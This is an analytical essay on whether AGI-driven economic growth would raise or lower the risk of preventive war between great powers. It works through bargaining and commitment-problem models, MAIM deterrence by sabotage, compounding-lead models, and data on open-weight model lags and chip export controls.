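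Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios for preventive action and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They find the risk highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect change to be rapid and the first state to develop and adopt AGI to keep its lead. The risk is lower if AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind may think it has time to catch up.

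They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. State B, having automated first, would be at the height of its relative power and could expect to lose that position once State A developed AGI too. So the country that gained most from growth would also have a preventive motive and might start the war itself.

A commentary by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, describes how the only state with AGI could put an enormous amount of expert labour to work on weapons and cyberattacks, and might be tempted to attack before others caught up. It would have better means of attack, and firmer evidence that the technology mattered, than a state trying to stop AGI from being built.

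Before anyone has AGI, leaders may not believe in it strongly enough to fight over it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss the danger as science fiction. They would find it hard to justify going to war with a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. But this restraint could weaken quickly as evidence accumulates.

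A series of RAND exercises gives some evidence that beliefs matter in this way. Participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive responses. These responses would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures, which could also exclude some of the people who might object to an attack from the decision. However, recommendations made in an exercise are weak evidence of what a president would do.

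Clark concludes from Burdette and Demelash's findings that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could increase the risk of war, even though keeping them uninformed seems plainly wrong. Drexler wants leaders to see the growth coming so that they will cooperate, but Burdette and Demelash find the risk of war greatest when leaders expect the growth and believe the first country to develop AGI will keep its advantage. The two views are compatible if the risk depends on whether leaders expect a share of the growth, but a government may become convinced that AGI is coming long before it has any assurance of a share.

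### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed "mutually assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They tried to turn the threat of preventive action into a source of stability. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) describe MAIM as an analogue of mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself.

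Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of the most powerful AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it would have less reason to start one that would probably fail. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt, through anything from covert cyber operations to physical attack. They also think the major powers are already close to this situation. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

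The proposal is meant to keep a state's resistance to a rival's bid for dominance well short of war. It could work if every government knew which projects its rivals would tolerate. Automation makes this hard to know, because the same data centres could raise a country's output, improve its weapons and train the AI system that gives it a lasting lead. One state might regard a project as ordinary economic growth while its rival sees a bid for dominance.

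Growth may also fail to dissuade states from sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between two powers as a series of games. When they play only once, cooperation produces the highest growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. Cooperation to limit the spread of AI becomes possible when Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both sides, such as misuse or loss of control of AI.

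### Planning to stop a rival

A government that fears coming second may also want plans of its own. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how AGI might affect competition between the United States and China. Stokes previously worked on national security in the Obama administration. His report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to have it, one has it, and both have it.

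Stokes lists faster economic growth among five ways AGI could change the balance of power, along with influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control of AI, and political effects. He stresses that none of this would happen automatically. A country would have to put AGI to work on valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. This would weaken the case for attacking a rival that made a breakthrough, since its lead in technology might never make it more powerful.

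He nevertheless recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The options range from diplomacy and espionage to cyber operations and military strikes on data centres, including preventive strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's suggestion that sabotage by cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also warns that officials would have to weigh the risk that strikes could lead to a general war.

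The recommendation is to study intervention, not to attack. Preparation could still alarm China, particularly if China expected the United States to act before it could protect its data centres. Each government might then fear a preemptive attack as well as a preventive one. Data centres are already targets in war. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

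The CNAS report's other recommendations could have opposing effects on the incentive to attack. The report recommends opening diplomatic channels with China on AI and putting AGI on the agenda, and notes that prospects for such talks improved after the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. It also recommends preventing American resources and technology from helping China develop AI. In Monteiro and Debs's model, sufficiently severe restrictions of this kind can make a weaker state prefer war. Stokes would also have the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first. A state that expected to copy its rival's system within months would have less need to destroy it.

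### The case against relying on threats

Several RAND researchers think threatening to attack AI projects would make the transition to advanced AI more dangerous. Michael Mazarr, who wrote the commentary on MAIM with two RAND colleagues, sets out an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that rivals would believe the threat, since carrying it out could mean war with a nuclear power. He also doubts that intelligence agencies could reliably tell how far a rival had progressed, and he sees no clear threshold at which sabotage should begin.

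Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear trigger, because a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Progress in AI is gradual and partly hidden in software. If State A attacks State B's AI project too early, it starts a conflict over something that might never have threatened it. If it waits for certainty, State B may already have what it wanted. Knowing this, State B may doubt that State A will ever attack, and so continue until State A feels forced to.

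*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI advanced to superintelligence over months or years. A sudden breakthrough could remove that time, but would be surprising given the fairly steady progress so far. A slower transition makes sabotage more feasible, but it also gives governments longer to find an alternative.

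Mazarr would rely on mutual restraint, assurances between the powers, and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, develop the idea of resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They draw on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race goes, so it does not require the United States to win the race or slow it down.

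This advice conflicts with MAIM over whether AI projects should be vulnerable. MAIM deters a bid for dominance only while rivals can disrupt it. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AI development across many protected data centres, with enough spare capacity to continue if a few were lost. An attack would then achieve less and require more resources, so State A would have less reason to launch one.

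But State A would also lose its means of stopping State B. If State A still expected State B to use its wealth against it, State A might attack before the protection was complete. Frelinger and Mueller's other measure, countering the weapons that a rival's AI makes possible, addresses this danger more directly if State A can afford the defences and get them in time.

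## The case that credible promises matter more than the size of the economy

Both of the preceding arguments depend on whether State A can count on a reasonable share of the growth. A third position holds that peace depends mainly on whether State B can credibly promise State A a share, and much less on the size of the economy. This position follows from the work of Fearon and Powell, who both explained preventive war as a commitment problem.

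Fearon starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements. State B may promise to keep today's terms forever, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and State A will have to give way because it would then fare worse in a war. State A can foresee this, and if it expects its decline to be large compared with its losses in a war, it prefers to fight now. This can happen even when both sides judge each other's strength correctly, and both would gain if State B could bind itself to its promise.

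Powell found the same mechanism behind preemptive attacks and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. In both cases, a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war. Before Powell, most formal work explained war as a result of hidden information, which he thought did not explain long wars well.

He also argued that disputes over something indivisible are really commitment problems. Suppose only one state can hold the lead in AI, and State A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. The two states could instead draw lots with the same odds. If the whole prize is worth 1, the draw is worth 0.6 to State A and 0.4 to State B, while war is worth 0.48 and 0.32. But if State A lost the draw, it would have nothing and could still go to war for 0.48, so State B would need to trust it to accept the result.

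### Why size alone cancels out

Suppose the pie is 1 today and 10 in every later period, and State A always has a 60 percent chance of winning a war. If war destroys a fifth of every pie, attacking gives State A an average of 48 percent of each one. State B can keep the peace by offering State A 48 percent of today's pie and of each larger pie later. State B does not have to promise the later shares in advance, because State A's threat to fight will be just as strong then and State B will have to make the same offer again.

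Military spending follows the same pattern in the standard model of a contest. Two equal rivals spend *x* and *y* on arms to win a prize worth *V*, and the first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). One more unit of spending raises the first rival's expected winnings by *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)², so it adds arms until this equals 1. The second rival faces the same choice, so *x* = *y* = *V*/4. Each rival spends a quarter of the prize, however large the prize is.

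As with the bargaining range, the cancellation holds only if war destroys the same fraction of a large economy as of a small one. A thousand times as much military spending might buy weapons that destroy a larger fraction, which would make war less attractive.

### What a power shift adds

Powell's model has a pie of constant size. A simple extension, which is not his own result, lets the pie grow from 1 today to *G* in every later period. State A's chance of winning a war is *p*₀ today and *p*₁ from the next period on. War destroys a fraction *d* of each period's pie, and the winner keeps the rest for good. With a discount factor of *β*, receiving 1 in every later period is worth *β*/(1 − *β*) today, which is 4 if *β* is 0.8.

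If State A attacks now, it can expect

*p*₀(1 − *d*)[1 + *βG*/(1 − *β*)].

If it keeps the peace, the most that State B can give it today is the whole pie, which is 1. In later periods State B gives it only enough to prevent a war at the new odds, which is *p*₁(1 − *d*)*G*. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + *p*₁(1 − *d*)*βG*/(1 − *β*).

State A attacks if war is worth more than this, that is, if

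*G* > [1 − *p*₀(1 − *d*)](1 − *β*) / [*β*(1 − *d*)(*p*₀ − *p*₁)].

Suppose State A's chance of winning falls from 60 to 50 percent, war destroys 20 percent of every pie, and *β* is 0.8. The threshold is then 0.104/0.064, or about 1.6, so the states stay at peace if output stays the same and fight if it doubles. If the odds do not shift, *p*₀ − *p*₁ is zero and no amount of growth causes war.

| Size of each later pie | What State A can expect from attacking now | The most it can get from peace | Share of later pies that would keep it at peace |
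|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.60 | 35% |
| 2 | 4.32 | 4.20 | 41.5% |
| 10 | 19.7 | 17.0 | 46.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,920 | 1,601 | 48.0% |

After the shift, State B will give State A 40 percent of output, because that is what a war at even odds is worth to State A. If State A needs more than that to stay at peace, war follows. If output doubles, State A needs 41.5 percent, so the two sides fight a war that destroys a fifth of everything over 1.5 percent of later output. State B would rather give up the extra 1.5 percent than fight, but State A knows that once it is weaker, State B would do better to go back to 40 percent, so State A cannot rely on a promise of more.

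The share in the last column rises with growth but never passes 48 percent. If State B could bind itself to give up 48 percent of later output, no amount of growth would lead State A to attack. Growth would make peace more attractive if the guaranteed share were larger, as Drexler argues, but if it were smaller, enough growth would always lead to war in this model, as Bonfatti and O'Rourke's results would suggest.

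The threshold also depends on how far State A's chance of winning falls and how destructive war is. If that chance drops by 5 percentage points instead of 10, output has to grow 3.3-fold before State A attacks. If it drops by more than about 16 points, State A attacks even without growth. If war destroys 90 percent of everything and the drop is again 10 points, output has to grow about 24-fold. Nuclear weapons therefore allow much more growth before State A attacks, but they do not remove the incentive to attack unless war would destroy everything or State A's chance of winning stays fixed.

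### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The example assumes that twice as much output is worth twice as much to State A, that State B cannot pay now with future output, and that the winner takes everything. It also assumes that State B dictates the terms of every later deal. Changing these and a few other assumptions one at a time gives very different thresholds.

| Change to the example | Growth factor above which State A attacks |
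|---|---|
| No change | 1.6 |
| Utility rises with the square root of wealth | 1.7 |
| The loser of a war keeps 20 percent of what survives | 2.9 |
| State A's chance falls in two steps of 5 points | 3.3 |
| The pie grows by the same factor in every period, without end | 1.08 |
| State B can pay today with 8 percent of the value of all later pies | No growth leads to war |
| State A gets at least 40 percent of what each later deal saves | No growth leads to war |
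| War now would destroy more than a third of later output | No growth leads to war |

Diminishing returns to wealth make little difference here, although the abundance argument relies on them. With square-root utility, State A dislikes gambling, so it would accept a certain 20 percent of the later pie instead of an even chance of winning a war. State B knows this and offers 20 percent rather than 40. State A's worse deal nearly offsets its greater reluctance to fight.

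Borrowing helps more. When output doubles, State A would have to receive 1.12 today to stay at peace, but only 1 is available to divide. State B could make up the difference by borrowing against a small part of its future wealth. Lenders would have to trust it to repay them, however, and lenders worldwide can provide no more than exists today. State B could instead transfer ownership of data centres or of shares in AI companies, but that would help only if it could not take them back once it was stronger.

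If the loser keeps something, State A has less to gain from fighting while its odds are good. The formula also overstates the appeal of limited attacks, because a strike that only delayed State B's automation by a few years would achieve less than the permanent victory in the example.

The assumption about later bargaining matters most. Each later deal saves the fifth of the pie that a war would have destroyed, and in the example State B keeps all of that saving. If State A could hold out for 40 percent of the saving, it would get 48 percent of each later pie. An even split of the saving would be more than enough. State A might get an even split if both governments expected to divide such gains equally, but it can't insist on one unless State B also loses something when talks fail.

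An attack today might also wreck the growth itself, a central point in the abundance argument. State A would then have better odds of winning now than later, but the prize would be much smaller. If fighting now would destroy more than a third of all later output, while a later war would destroy only a fifth, growth never gives State A a reason to attack. A war that destroyed chip factories early in the transition might well do that much damage.

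The exact threshold is a poor guide to when real states would fight, because it depends heavily on whether growth continues. In the example, the economy grows once, by 1.6-fold in one period, and then stops. If each period lasts five years, that is about 10 percent a year, which is above ordinary growth, and a discount factor of 0.8 means valuing output about 4 percent less for each year of delay. If growth continues without end, 1.6 percent a year is enough for war, yet rival powers have often grown faster than that without fighting. The condition on State A's expected share is more useful because it holds under either assumption.

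### Slow decline can also lead to war

Spreading State A's decline over two periods doubles the threshold in the example, which fits Powell's emphasis on large, rapid shifts. But Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after a delay. This result connects bargaining models with power transition theory, which traces major wars to long-term changes in leading states' strength.

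Persistence matters because the rising state can wait. Suppose total output is 1 every year, both states value next year's output at 99 percent of this year's, and war destroys 10 percent of output. Without war, all present and future output is worth 100. State A has an 80 percent chance of winning today, so an attack is worth 72 to it, which is 80 percent of the 90 that would remain after a war.

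If State A's chance of winning falls by 3 points once, State B can get about 20.5 by waiting a year and then attacking. The two states' demands then total 92.5 out of 100, which leaves room for a deal. If State A's chance keeps falling by 3 points a year for 20 years, State B can accept whatever it gets in the meantime and attack at the end, which is worth about 59 today. The demands then total 131, so no peaceful division of the 100 can satisfy both states.

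Growth makes this problem worse because State B gives up less by waiting when there will be more to divide later. A country that automated gradually but kept pulling ahead might therefore create as much danger as one that made a sudden leap. Krainin's point about delay also means that if State A stayed peaceful for a few years while falling behind, this would not show that it had accepted its decline.

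Economic growth does not always shift military power. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points to Japan and Germany, whose economies rose rapidly relative to the American economy in the 1980s. Both chose not to build powerful militaries or nuclear weapons, and the United States never considered them security threats. Iran was not catching up economically, yet a decision to build a nuclear weapon would have transformed its military position.

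Japan and Germany were also American allies, so Washington had other reasons not to fear them. Still, the comparison suggests that *p*₁ depends partly on what State B decides to do with its wealth. A promise not to turn growth into weapons could then be enough, and State A might find it easier to check than a promise about how State B will bargain in ten years. This works less well for automation if the same AI systems can run factories and design weapons.

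### Why promises could fail during an AI takeoff

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt applies Fearon's argument to AI takeoff, by which he means a period when automated research makes technology, including military technology, advance much faster. Governments keep many of their commitments today because they deal with each other repeatedly and can expect punishment if they break their word. But a state that got far enough ahead during a takeoff might be able to take control of the world before anyone could retaliate.

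Growth and technology affect such promises differently. If State B breaks a promise, it gains *t* once, and State A retaliates by imposing a loss of *r* in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.8, State B keeps its word as long as *t* is less than 4*r*. If growth multiplies both the gain and the loss by ten, this condition stays the same. If State B's new weapons cut State A's ability to retaliate to a tenth of what it was, State B keeps its word only when *t* is less than 0.4*r*.

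Cotton-Barratt uses the term "fundamental instability" for a situation in which there is no peace that both sides want to maintain. It could arise if one state were about to outmatch all others and could not credibly promise not to disempower them. It could also arise if technology came to favour attack, because even a state clearly ahead might then strike a rival to stop it from developing something dangerous. If a coming technology would let one state destroy another's nuclear forces in a first strike, the threatened state might have a reason to fight before the technology existed.

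He distinguishes this from "failure to navigate", in which a workable peace exists but leaders do not reach it. They might hold out for a share they wrongly think is fair, or lack the time to build trust in an arrangement nobody has tried before. National pride would rule out deals that limit sovereignty. Leaders might also choose a war that is bad for their country but helps them consolidate personal power through AI. Cotton-Barratt thinks this failure is probably the easier one to prevent, through better analysis and early agreements.

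His advice to share power over AI, and not only its benefits, follows from the model. His reason is that many people and institutions value power for its own sake. But sharing power would also make State A's chance of winning fall less, and if it did not fall at all, State B would have no promise to break. Payments in goods, however generous, would not reduce the fall.

The speed of the transition matters for the same reason. Cotton-Barratt expects a lasting slowdown in AI to reduce the risk of war, but he is wary of temporary pauses. Progress might be more abrupt after a pause, or a state might keep developing AI in secret, and either would make the shift in power larger and faster. A well-timed pause could still help if governments used it to reach a common understanding.

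Cotton-Barratt does not estimate how likely war would be. He notes that someone with no view about the mechanism might think a takeoff equally likely to cut or raise the risk tenfold. Even that would be alarming, because if the annual chance of nuclear war were 0.5 percent, a tenfold cut would remove 0.45 percentage points and a tenfold rise would add 4.5.

### Why both sides might choose sabotage

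A similar failure occurs without a war in Root's single-round game, where the United States and China sabotage each other and forgo the faster growth that cooperation would bring. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting against the other, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

To see what produces this result, suppose that each country gets half of the pie without sabotage. If only one country sabotages the other, its share rises to 80 percent but the pie shrinks. If both do it, the damage happens twice and they divide what is left equally. The figures below are percentages of the undamaged pie, whatever its size.

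| | Each act of sabotage destroys a quarter of the pie | Each act of sabotage destroys half of the pie |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country sabotages | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only one country sabotages | 60 for the saboteur, 15 for its rival | 40 for the saboteur, 10 for its rival |
| Both countries sabotage | 28 each | 12.5 each |

When sabotage destroys a quarter of the economy, a country gains from it whatever its rival does. It gets 60 instead of 50 against a peaceful rival, and 28 instead of 15 against a hostile one. When sabotage destroys half, a country does best to match what it expects its rival to do, so either mutual cooperation or mutual sabotage can sustain itself. Both results stay the same if the economy is ten times larger.

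Root's conclusion therefore depends on sabotage shifting the countries' shares by more than it shrinks the total. It also assumes that sabotage works reliably and has few drawbacks for the country that uses it, and that the two countries cannot make a binding agreement. Mazarr's doubts about threats to sabotage AI projects, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, are relevant here because sabotage would no longer be the best reply to a cooperating rival if it often failed or risked a nuclear war.

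Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each makes the rivalry more intense. This is unexpected for repeated play, which usually helps rivals cooperate because they can punish each other later. But a rival can punish only if it can still hit back, and it might lose that ability if the other side wins the race outright.

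Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, the situation shown in the right-hand column of the table. They accept two assumptions often used to justify racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. But they argue that these assumptions also make a race extremely dangerous, because it could lead to war between great powers or to losing control of the AI. If so, a government that trusted its rival to hold back would prefer to hold back too. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

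This disagreement is mainly about how much each side would lose in a race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave the size of that loss open and examine how it affects behaviour. In their game, two countries each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to speed up development by spending less on reducing risks. Exactly one of them develops AGI, and the other benefits only by adopting it afterwards. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, both tend to speed up. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable.

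In a game like this, growth affects the decision mainly through the difference between coming first and coming second. Suppose speeding up raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. If first place is worth 10 and second place 8, speeding up adds 0.5 to the country's expected payoff. If second place is worth nothing, it adds 2.5, and the country will accept five times as much risk. A credible promise to share AGI would therefore weaken the incentive to race even if it added nothing to total output.

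The same difference can make rivals race even when both expect to end up worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which countries hurry to deploy AGI although they expect a net loss from it. "Preemption" here means deploying first, not attacking. A country that expects to lose 1 if it deploys first and 5 if its rival does will deploy.

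The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they do not change these payoffs. Abraham and colleagues also expect the incentives to favour speed until countries can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks. In both models, the prospect of a richer winner does not by itself give a government a reason to slow down.

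## Whether automation widens or narrows the gap between rivals

In the bargaining model, growth leads to war only if State A also expects its chance of winning to fall. The risk of war therefore depends largely on whether automation lets the leading country pull further ahead or other countries can copy the technology and keep up.

### How a lead could compound

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that one country might come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone. Under ordinary growth, if two economies both double every 30 years, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. Full automation could make the larger economy grow faster, because output could then buy more labour.

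Davidson illustrates this with an equation for each country's output:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the country's starting output and *k* is the strength of the feedback. At any moment the economy grows at the rate *kY*. Suppose *k* is 0.1 and two countries start with outputs of 1.2 and 1.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share |
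|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 12% | 10% | 55% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| 8 | 30 | 5 | 300% | 50% | 86% |

The follower's economy grows fivefold in eight years, but its share of the total falls from 45 to 14 percent. Throughout, it reaches each level of output exactly 20 months after the leader did. This delay matters more over time because the leader's growth accelerates, so its economy expands by a larger factor in 20 months.

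The equation gives the leader infinite output after 8.3 years, so it cannot describe a real economy for long. One country could become nearly the whole world economy only if output eventually doubled every couple of years. Davidson thinks output could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

### Trade, copying and coalitions

Countries that trade with one another grow as a group, which makes it harder for one of them to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the other three quarters could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

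Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if the American economy grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, its share would rise from 25 to about 70 percent. China might pass 50 percent if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-out. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

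Dependence on other countries is another obstacle. Firms in many countries perform essential steps in making advanced chips, and to replace the machines made by the Dutch company ASML, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson is not convinced that this would stop a determined country. He supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would then recover in 19 months if its output doubled every year, or in 11 days if it doubled every week. A leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw unless it got terms that preserved its lead.

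He takes copying more seriously. A country at the frontier has to make discoveries itself, while others can imitate them, and imitation helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can train their own on its outputs, and anyone who gets hold of a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

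AI labour would also be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI systems direct German workers who build robots in German factories. Those robots, and the robots they go on to build, are then in Germany. If several AI companies compete for this work, the German firms may keep most of the gains. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that its own companies want to make and that raise American output.

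A small extension of the equation, which Davidson does not make, shows how much copying and trade could matter. Suppose each country's growth rate depends on its own output plus a fraction *m* of its rival's, because it can buy or copy part of what the rival produces. The table again starts with outputs of 1.2 and 1.

| Fraction *m* of the rival's output that adds to growth | Leader's share once its economy has grown 25-fold |
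|---|---|
| 0 | 86% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 100% | 55%, the same as at the start |

When *m* is 50 percent, the lead still compounds, but a 25-fold expansion raises the leader's share by only 8 percentage points.

A coalition that outgrew everyone else would also set a precedent that its own members might fear. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could keep a coalition together. He thinks a single country avoids the problem because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. He also suggests members could use AI to commit to never splitting. But if such commitments were possible, State B could use one to reassure State A.

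Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any government would do so, since it would reduce the country's own output and shut out friendly democracies. He thinks the United States and its allies would most likely do it by extending today's controls on AI chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power might also try.

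He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop this. State A's leaders could see such an effort under way and would have good reason to expect a large decline.

### Resources that nobody owns yet

Davidson makes a separate argument about unclaimed resources, especially those in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have an enormous economic advantage.

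If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their output, no country's share would rise, but a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose State B has 90 percent of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once State B reaches the limits of technology, State A can catch up. But if State B has by then claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources, it stays far richer even when both have the same technology. If the first country to arrive could take nearly everything, even a modest lead might be enough to secure a lasting advantage. Davidson does not settle whether the first country could do this. In either case, State A would have to act before State B had secured its claim.

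### When a head start becomes lasting dominance

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma models how strong copying has to be for a follower to stay competitive. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself so strongly that no policy available to the rival can restore the balance in time. Such a lead does not necessarily allow the leader to coerce other countries. That would take a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others in a lasting way.

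The model has two blocs and assumes that AI can do any work people can do. It tracks three gaps between the blocs: the quality of their AI technology, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have for running it. Better technology encourages wider use, wider use generates experience that improves the technology, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and market saturation counteract this feedback by helping the lagging bloc catch up.

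Let *T* be the technology gap and *D* the deployment gap, both measured in logarithms. When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, the gaps change each year as follows, in simplified notation:

change in *T* = *aD* − *cT*

change in *D* = *gT* − *wD*

Here *a* is how much the leader learns from wider use, *g* is how much better technology encourages use, and *c* and *w* are the rates at which the two gaps would close on their own. The lead compounds if *ag* is greater than *cw*. For example, if *c* and *w* are both 0.2, each gap would halve on its own in about three and a half years. The gaps close if *a* and *g* are both 0.1, but if both are 0.3, the leader pulls away even though its rival keeps copying it.

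A lead can also compound if AI improves AI so fast that the technology gap grows by itself, which amounts to a negative *c*. When hardware is scarce, a lead can compound in a third way. The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, uses them to deploy more AI, and learns more from that deployment. The shortage slows the leader but may also keep its rival from catching up.

Because most of these quantities are unknown, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges and head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth of them, the rivals tended back towards parity. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which requires growing about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In the remaining runs, the lead was compounding, but after 20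 years the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average.

These percentages depend on the simulations' assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma let the technology gap's own growth rate range from −0.3 to 0.5, with every value equally likely, which made AI progress self-reinforcing in about five-eighths of the runs. Roughly 78 percent of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap. Among the other runs, only about 5 percent did, and a little over half tended towards parity. The simulations are better evidence that lasting dominance depends mainly on whether AI improves itself faster than others can copy it.

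Sytsma also tested two policies that could be adopted once the leader was five times as rich. The stronger one restricted the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure.

| | AI progress is self-reinforcing | AI progress is not self-reinforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold gap avoided by weak restrictions | 3% | 30% |
| Hundredfold gap avoided by strong restrictions | 12% | 93% |
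| Average delay from strong restrictions, where the gap still occurred | 1.3 years | 6.9 years |

Earlier action worked better, especially when progress was self-reinforcing. A government that believed these results would want to act before it could be sure the gap was widening. It might also be able to impose such restrictions only by force, because peaceful supply controls work best for the country that dominates the supplies.

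The model leaves out alliances and trade between the blocs, both of which could help a follower. It also assumes that copying does not speed up as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if it did, the gap would tend to settle at a very large but finite size.

### How far Chinese models lag

So far, advanced AI models have spread quickly. The best available comparison is between closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. The strongest closed models are American, and the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models, counting from the date Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released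 the weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer lags. On Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests may measure the gap better, since developers cannot train their models on questions they haven't seen.

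Cyberattack skills matter more directly to military power. Open-weight models lag by 6 to 7 months in these skills, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that this gap has broadly held.

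The general lag has also shrunk over a longer period. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, it peaked at nearly 10 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. But all these figures compare released models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones. If American companies keep their strongest systems for internal research, the lag could be much longer.

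### What chip export controls have done

Hardware has spread much less. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. With equally good models, China could run only about a seventh as many AI workers as the United States. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025, which proved slightly early. It also predicted that America's lead in total computing power would matter more for economic transformation.

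American export controls help keep the hardware gap wide by restricting sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each has roughly a seventh of the rated performance.

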